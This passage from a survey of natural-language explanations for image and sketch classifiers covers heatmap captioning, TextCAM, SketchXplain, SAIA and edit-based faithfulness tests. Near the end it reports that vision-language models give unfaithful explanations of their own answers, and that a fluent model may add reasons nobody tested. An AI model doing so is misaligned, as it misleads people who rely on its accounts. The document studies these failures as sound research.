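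- **Important parts.** The software divides the box into nine as well, and reports the three parts with the highest average heat.
- **Main colours.** These come from a list of 93 colour names.

The captions then go to ChatGPT together with a question, such as whether the classifier is working properly.

For the sword, this template could report a bright area near the top of the page and give its main colour as black. It has no slot for shape, so it couldn't mention curved edges unless somebody added one. The COCO labels include "knife" but not "sword", so the caption might well describe a knife.

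The evaluation consists of examples, and some of their captions are wrong. One describes a go-kart and its driver as a car. Another labels one of two identical objects a kite and the other a bird. Tursun and colleagues corrected these captions before passing them to ChatGPT, and added a hint in the go-kart case.

In an example without corrections, the prompt paired the heatmap for the classifier's "tiger cat" output with a caption describing a dog, and the heatmap for its "bull mastiff" output with a caption describing a cat. ChatGPT replied that each heatmap was strongly active on the corresponding animal, and that the classifier could probably tell cats from dogs. Somebody may have swapped the captions by mistake, but as written they were evidence of a serious fault, and ChatGPT treated them as reassuring.

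More recent systems give the picture itself to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, first black out the areas that a heatmap marks as unimportant. If $v$ is the heatmap's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, they multiply the pixel by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta - v)}}$$

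which is close to 1 where $v$ is well above the threshold $\beta$ and close to 0 where it is well below. A large $\alpha$ makes the transition sharper. The vision-language model receives the masked picture and the classifier's label, explains how they are related, and gives a score from 0 to 5 for how well the visible area supports the label.

Nguyen and his co-authors read 200 of these outputs and accepted 85.6% of those from GPT-4o-mini and 79.4% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the models saw an ordinary coloured heatmap laid over the picture, they accepted only 75.6% and 54.2%, so masking helped. The models' scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.71 between researchers.

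An output was acceptable if it contained no incorrect information, matched the predicted object and agreed with its own score. "Curved edges at the tip" and "a sharp point at the tip" could both pass, since the drawing has both. The vision-language model also has the label "sword", so it can select whichever visible property best suits a sword. The naming problem that affects people remains, because the model is also guessing.

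In one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 networks to separate cats from dogs, giving some of them a known fault by using cat pictures with a red dot in the corner. The share of pictures on which the pipeline found a problem correlated with the kind of training (absolute correlation 0.70). This is useful for finding biased classifiers, but the heatmap can show this fault without any words because the dot is always in the corner.

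### Words from the classifier's own features

"Curved" and "pointed" describe the same pixels, so a system that chooses between them needs more information than the heatmap's location. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, get it from the feature maps that the heatmap combines. For each feature map $j$, they find the training pictures that activate it most and least. They convert these pictures into CLIP's numerical representation and compute the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. For a new picture $x$ and class $c$, they then add up the directions:

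$$T_c(x) = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the average activation of feature map $j$ and $w_j^c$ is its weight in the heatmap. CLIP represents words in the same space as pictures, so the last step is to find a few words from a prepared vocabulary that together come close to $T_c(x)$. The method needs no human explanations or further training.

One test of TextCAM used computer-generated scenes and two classifiers that shared the same features. One classified objects by shape and the other by colour. Their heatmaps for a blue cube were nearly identical, but TextCAM gave the word "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. Its top word was right for all 100 test pictures with each classifier. This is good evidence that a method can recover a distinction that the heatmap loses, though this version of the task was easy because the vocabulary contained only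 six words.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on different kinds of picture and assigned them words from a list of 590 for colour, shape and texture. Networks trained on sketches and QuickDraw doodles mostly received shape words, while the network trained on clip art received relatively more colour words. These results are as expected, but "shape" is much less specific than "curved edges".

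The method can use weights from several kinds of heatmap, including Finer-CAM, which compares a class with its rivals. For the sword, the words could therefore describe the margin over the knife instead of the sword score alone. But the formula makes it hard to mention a missing feature. If a feature map responds only to corners where a straight edge meets a curved one, its activation $a_j$ on this drawing is zero, so it adds nothing to $T_c(x)$.

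Related methods are also designed to exclude irrelevant descriptions. *Text-To-Concept*, an earlier method, translates the features of the whole image into words. In one example from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), it produced "cushions", a prominent but irrelevant part of the picture. The newer method, TEXTER, isolates the features that matter to the decision before translating them.

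*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) presents FaithTrace, which scores each candidate text by its influence on the prediction. A directional derivative measures how fast a quantity changes for a small step in a chosen direction. If $z$ stands for the picture's features, $v_t$ for the direction that represents text $t$, and $m$ for the margin between sword and knife, the corresponding measure would be

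$$I_t = \nabla m(z)\cdot v_t$$

Unlike TextCAM's sum, this value can be large for a feature that the drawing lacks, because it measures what adding a little more of the feature would do. A strongly negative value for "a straight edge meeting a curved one" would make that corner promising to test. The value is still a form of sensitivity, so the effect of a small step may not predict the effect of a large one. The step also changes internal features, and there may be no drawing that produces exactly that change.

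### Explanations made of strokes

Explanations for drawings can use strokes instead of regions. *Prediction With Visual Evidence* (2023) criticises heatmaps of sketches because the marked regions mean little to people and the maps ignore how classes are related. Its method takes a sketch and the classifier's decision as input. A sketch parser divides the drawing into strokes while preserving their geometry, and a counterfactual map generator then identifies the strokes most characteristic of a particular class.

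The output is positive and negative evidence for the answer to "Why is this sketch an X?" For the sword, a curved line at the tip might be positive evidence and a plain handle negative. The experiments used two public collections, Sketchy-COCO and TU-Berlin, and the explanations reportedly distinguish classes better and are easier for people to understand. This kind of negative evidence differs from a missing feature because it consists of strokes that are in the drawing.

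*SketchXAI* describes a way to change strokes automatically. Its classifier receives the shape, location and drawing order of each stroke separately. In the "transfer" task, an optimiser moves the strokes without changing their shapes until the classifier predicts a different class. For example, the seat of a chair becomes the head of a broom. When the target for a drawing of the sun was "apple", the result looked more like a pineapple, which exposed a weakness in what the classifier had learned about apples.

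This could produce a corner on the sword only if the drawing already contained a suitable straight stroke, since the optimiser can't straighten a curved one. That is a serious restriction, because shape matters most to this classifier. A small version was 86.1% accurate on 345 classes of doodle, but 81.4% accurate without location information and 31.0% without shape information.

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, use strokes as the explanation itself. Their system takes a photograph and draws a sketch of what supposedly mattered:

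1. A concept bottleneck, a network that has to predict named concepts before it predicts the label, reports properties such as "raised inner brow". The label "surprised" then depends on those concepts.
2. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for each concept, to locate it in the photograph.
3. Another network extracts detailed lines from the photograph, and the system keeps mainly those in the important places.
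4. An optimiser adjusts 24 strokes over 1,000 steps so that, in CLIP's representation, the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted label.

The face classifier learned from photographs labelled with 12 facial movements. A separate program supplied the expression labels. For skin lesions, the concepts were asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter. Simple measurements of each photograph served as the labels.

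In the largest user study, 176 people saw pictures of faces for a fraction of a second and chose the expression and the facial movements. At 33 milliseconds, the sketches conveyed the classifier's label better than the original photographs. With slightly longer displays, people recalled more of the relevant movements from these sketches than from heatmaps, plain outlines or ordinary AI-generated sketches. In interviews, 19 people discussed the face explanations and 10 people without medical training discussed the lesions. Some noticed wrinkles or broken borders that they had missed, while others found the extra lines distracting.

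These studies show that people understand the sketches quickly, but not that the sketches are faithful to the classifier. Participants had to say which expression a sketch conveyed, not predict what the classifier would do with another face. The fourth step also pulls the sketch towards the predicted label, so a sketch may look "surprised" partly because the optimiser pushed it towards that label. This pull is dropped for the last 30% of the optimisation steps, and is not used at all for the skin lesions. Zhang and colleagues call this stage "rationalization" because it uses networks other than the one that made the prediction.

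The concept bottleneck may be more useful for the sword than the sketches are. Suppose a drawing classifier had to predict "a straight edge meets a curved one" before it predicted the label. Switching that concept from absent to present and recalculating the label would not require drawing anything. But this would test only the last part of the classifier, and someone would have to think of the concept before training.

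### Narratives from counterfactual pairs

If a system has an original and an edited version with different labels, a language model can describe the difference between them. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, do this for tabular data, not images. They use two datasets. In one, a small decision tree uses people's age, occupation and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. In the other, the tree predicts which passengers on the *Titanic* survived.

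Standard software first finds a changed version of each person that gets a different prediction. A language model with 32 billion parameters then writes an explanation of the change. These explanations are the training data for much smaller models. After training, one small model writes three drafts and another combines them into a final narrative.

| | Large model alone | Two small models |
|---|---|---|
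| All changes listed correctly, income data | 86.5% | 98.0% |
| All changes listed correctly, *Titanic* data | 59.0% | 78.0% |
| Overall clarity, rated by 15 people (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the prompt contains both versions of the person and the model can list the changes by comparing them. Saying which change mattered is harder. In one example, occupation, marital status and race all changed. One draft overstated the role of race, and another speculated that race had no direct effect. The second model resolves such conflicts by comparing the drafts with the data, but restoring the original race and rerunning the decision tree would settle this one.

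Giving the language model a pair of drawings would bring back the naming problem, because the model would first have to recognise the changed pixels or strokes as a corner.

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) starts from counterfactual images and uses language and vision-language models to turn them into text. The resulting statements describe how the classifier behaves in general, not how it handles one picture. To verify each proposed explanation, GIFT changes images accordingly and measures the effect on the classifier. Zablocki and colleagues applied it to computer-generated objects, faces and driving scenes, and report finding unexpected biases as well as sensible rules. Of the methods that write about images from counterfactual pairs, GIFT comes closest to what is needed for the sword, because a plausible description is only a candidate until a further edit supports it.

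### Agents that run their own experiments

An explanation can also come from a model that plans the edits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that runs on a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024). Given a vision model and a concept such as "teacher", SAIA forms a hypothesis about what the vision model relies on, tests it and revises it. It can look up the highest-scoring pictures, generate new ones, edit pictures, run the vision model and keep notes.

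When the agent reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model checks it by writing prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the concept, but only one has the attribute that supposedly matters. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too close, the agent has to start another round of experiments. Most runs finish after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues built 130 vision models so that they would know what each one relied on. Each combines an object detector with a second network that checks for a condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the condition is not met. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better over successive rounds, and ended up better than those from agents without the checking stage. When a language model compared descriptions with the true condition, it preferred SAIA's to those of the simpler methods about 60% of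 the time for models that relied strongly on the condition, which is a modest improvement.

Combinations of attributes were harder. Five more models required two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in four cases. Five others accepted either attribute, and SAIA found both in only one case, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A classifier that accepts either a sword's tip or its guard could cause the same mistake.

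Li and co-authors also applied SAIA to existing models. They report that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They warn that poor generated images can mislead the agent and that the language model's expectations can cause confirmation bias. SAIA did worse on models with unusual preferences, such as one that detected aprons better on men. Expectations can also mislead a person who thinks of corners because they know about knives, but SAIA's tests can reveal the agent's mistakes.

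Without such tests, an automatically written report describes only whatever the system happened to examine. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a class, then has a language model write about the classifier based on those images. This needs no collection of drawings and can reveal what the classifier treats as a typical "sword", but a particular drawing may have got its label for a different reason.

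Vision-language models can also classify a picture and explain their own answer, but the explanation is not necessarily faithful just because the same network wrote both. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, tested faithfulness on 120 questions about pictures. Their software extracts the visual concepts that an explanation cites, edits them in the picture with in-fill and runs the model on the question again. A language model then helps to score whether the answer and explanation changed consistently. They found substantial gaps in faithfulness in several models, so a classifier's own explanation needs an edit test as much as one from any other source.

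### Human statements or tested statements?

Somebody who wants to train a dedicated writer for drawings has to choose its examples. One option is to collect sentences that people wrote. The usual training objective then rewards the network for giving a high probability $q$ to the person's sentence $t$:

$$\text{Loss} = -\log q(t \mid x, P, Q)$$

where $x$ is the drawing, $P$ the predicted class and $Q$ the counter class. The classifier enters this formula only through its label. Suppose classifier A answers "knife" whenever the tip has the corner, and classifier B whenever the handle has rivets. Both label this drawing a sword, so $x$, $P$ and $Q$ are the same. A writer that perfectly imitates people would produce the sentence about the corner for both classifiers, and it would be false for B.

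Giving the heatmap as well to the network that writes the explanations may not solve this. Training on people's statements rewards the network for writing what sounds right to people. If people mostly wrote what they already knew about knives and paid little attention to the heatmap, the network will learn to do the same.

The other option is to keep a statement only if it passes an edit test. The examples for A and B would then differ, because the corner would pass for A and the rivets for B. The writer would need either information about the classifier, such as its feature maps, or separate training for each classifier. Otherwise it could learn only which features matter to classifiers on average.

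Statements that pass the test can still be false, because an edit may change more than it should. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 statements, of which 100 are true. If 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones pass, 90 of each will remain, and half of the training data will be false. A second, equally accurate test with a different editing method would leave 81 true statements and 9 false ones, provided the two methods make unrelated mistakes.

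The test also gives the writer an incentive to be vague. "Had the tip looked more like a knife's" would pass very often, because it lets the editor change almost anything. Hiding the counter class from the editor is a sensible precaution. If the editor receives only "make one edge of the tip straight, so that it meets the curved edge at a corner", it can't use the counter class as a cue to add a knife's handle. Smaller edits should also count for more, or the writer will learn to recommend redrawing the whole blade.

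The computing time is manageable for drawings. The invented collection described earlier has 100,000 pairs of a drawing and a close rival. If each pair needs ten proposals, each with one main edit and three control edits, that makes 4 million edited drawings. At BagNet's speed of about 155 images a second, classifying them would take around seven hours. Producing the edits would take one machine about 463 days if a generator needed ten seconds for each, but a program that reshapes strokes directly could be far faster.

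People's statements are still valuable as examples of wording because they contain terms, such as "guard" and "blunt end", that an automatic search would never invent. A reasonable compromise is to train the network on human sentences first, then use the edit tests to train it on which ones to favour. People who don't know the classifier's answers could also check whether the edited drawings contain the named feature. This training scheme is a proposal. GIFT and SAIA use tests to check or revise statements, not to train the network that writes them.

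### The knife statement, from proposal to sentence

A pipeline for the drawing would begin with a contrastive heatmap that is bright at the tip. A vision-language model that sees the drawing, the heatmap and both class names might propose that the curved edges favour "sword" and that a corner between a straight edge and a curved one would favour "knife". At this stage both are guesses. The pipeline then redraws the tip in two ways, makes control edits of the same size and runs the classifier on every version. With invented scores, the results might be:

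| Version of the drawing | Margin of sword over knife | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 | Sword |
| Both edges of the tip straight | 0.50 | Sword |
| One edge straight, meeting the curved one | −0.25 | Knife |
| Guard redrawn | 1.00 | Sword |
| Handle redrawn | 1.25 | Sword |

The corner passes the test. If most other corners at the tip also give "knife", the pipeline can write, "If one edge of the tip had been straight and had met the curved edge at a corner, the network would have labelled this drawing a knife."

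Straightening both curved edges reduced the sword's margin over the knife by 0.75, but the classifier still labelled the drawing a sword. It is therefore accurate to say that the curved edges helped, but false to say that the drawing would have been labelled a knife without them.

Most of the separate parts exist already:

| Step | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a feature | TextCAM's words and SAIA's hypotheses, mostly for photographs | Reliable names for relations between strokes, such as a corner |
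| Edit it | Text-guided editing of photographs, and moving strokes in *SketchXAI* | Reshaping one named part of a drawing on instruction |
| Run the classifier again | Automatic experiments in SAIA and verification in GIFT | Control edits of equal size for every statement |
| Write the sentence | Narratives for tables, and general descriptions of image classifiers | A sentence about one drawing that claims only what its edits showed |

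A fluent language model is most likely to cause trouble in the last step, because it can add a reason that nobody tested. It would be safer to store the edit, the labels and the margins as a short record, and to reject any sentence that mentions a feature missing from that record. The pipeline also needs a way to report failure. After ten rounds, SAIA returns its best hypothesis even if none has passed its check. For a statement about a single drawing, "no tested explanation found" would be a better output than the most convincing failed hypothesis.
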